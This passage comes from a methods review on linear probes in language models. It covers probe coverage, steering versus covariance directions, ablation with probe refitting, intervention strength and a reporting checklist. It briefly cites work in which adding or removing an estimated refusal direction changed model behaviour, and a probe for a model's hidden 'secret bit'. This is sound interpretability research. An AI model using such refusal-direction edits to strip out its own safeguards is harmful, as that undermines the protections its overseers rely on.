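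The quotient can also show that a set of probes does not cover a new target. Lee and Kondor built a quotient from eight probes and tried to transfer a ninth, for privacy violations, which had only 1.4% of its direction inside the quotient. Its AUROC in Mistral was 0.68 through the quotient and 0.93 through a map of the full hidden states. They regard the higher score as hiding a lack of coverage. But the probe transferred through the full map was accurate, so the quotient's advantage is that it shows the lack of coverage, even though it does not improve predictions. This sign is imprecise, because a target outside the quotient may still correlate with targets inside it. The percentage is a ratio of lengths, so it depends on the coordinates, as a cosine does.

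### Interventions

An intervention can show that the model uses a target, which even a normalised score cannot do, but the result depends on which vector the researcher adds. In the example with two coordinates correlated at 0.8, call the first target $a$ and the second $b$. Adding the probe direction for $a$, which is $(1, 0)$, raises the score for $a$ by 1 and leaves the score for $b$ unchanged. Adding the covariance direction $(1, 0.8)$ raises the scores by 1 and 0.8. The first result suggests that researchers can control the two targets separately, while the second suggests that the targets are entangled.

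In the same example, an intervention for $b$ can change the model's output even if the model doesn't use $b$. Suppose the output depends only on the first coordinate. Adding the covariance direction for $b$, $(0.8, 1)$, changes the output because it also changes $a$, while adding the probe direction, $(0, 1)$, does not. To test whether the model uses $b$, the researcher has to change the score for $b$ while holding the score for $a$ fixed. Park and colleagues' definition of a steering direction similarly requires it to change the target concept without affecting concepts that can vary independently of it.

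The strength of an intervention also affects comparisons between targets. A coefficient of 5 changes the hidden state more when the vector is longer, and the same change is proportionally larger at layers where hidden states are smaller. Yao and colleagues describe a method that scales each direction to length 1 and multiplies it by the standard deviation of the hidden states along that direction. Testing random directions at the same strength then shows how much effect an arbitrary disturbance of that size would have.

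Removing a direction may also leave some of the target linearly decodable, even without a second copy elsewhere in the network. *Refit the Probe* summarises this problem in its subtitle, "Single-Direction Ablation Is Not a Necessity Test". In the six-state example, the probe direction for the logit margin is $(1, 0)$. Removing it leaves only $h_2$, which correlates with the removed coordinate, so a refitted probe still predicts the margin with an $R^2$ of 0.25. Removing the covariance direction $(2, 1)$ instead leaves a coordinate that is uncorrelated with the margin, and the refitted probe's $R^2$ is 0. If the behaviour persists after the first removal, the model may be using the information left in $h_2$.

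Success with one kind of intervention doesn't guarantee success with another. Arditi and others estimated a direction for refusal and found, in separate experiments, that adding it to the hidden states and removing it both changed the model's behaviour. Yao and colleagues point out that removal depends only on the line along which the vector points, while addition also depends on the vector's length, so the two results support different claims.

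Success for one target does not carry over to another with a similar probe score. Of the two directions in Jayabahu's instructed Gemma model, the one that predicted the secret bit better had much less effect on the answers. Kutluozen and colleagues expect directions with low reverse scores to work for steering on familiar inputs but fail more often on new ones, though they have not tested this.

### A reporting checklist

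Garg, Kutluozen and colleagues, and Yao and colleagues each recommend some of the following for studies that rely on probes. The rest follow from the examples above.

- **Target:** State how the target is coded, and give the layer and token position of the hidden states.
- **Baseline:** Choose the simple description of the input before looking at probe scores. Report its score next to the probe's, along with chance and an estimate of the ceiling.
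- **Controls:** Include a control that preserves the most likely shortcut, and report how much its score varies between runs.
- **Reverse score:** Report how much of the hidden states' variance the target explains, and compare it with the maximum possible for a target with that number of components.
- **Directions:** Report the correlation between the probes' scores and the correlation between the targets on the same inputs. If cosines appear, name the coordinates or inner product.
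- **Coverage:** For a set of probes, report the rank of the stacked weights and whether any probes are nearly redundant.
- **Interventions:** Give the vector and its strength, the effect of random directions of equal strength, and the change in the other targets' scores. After a removal, refit the probe.
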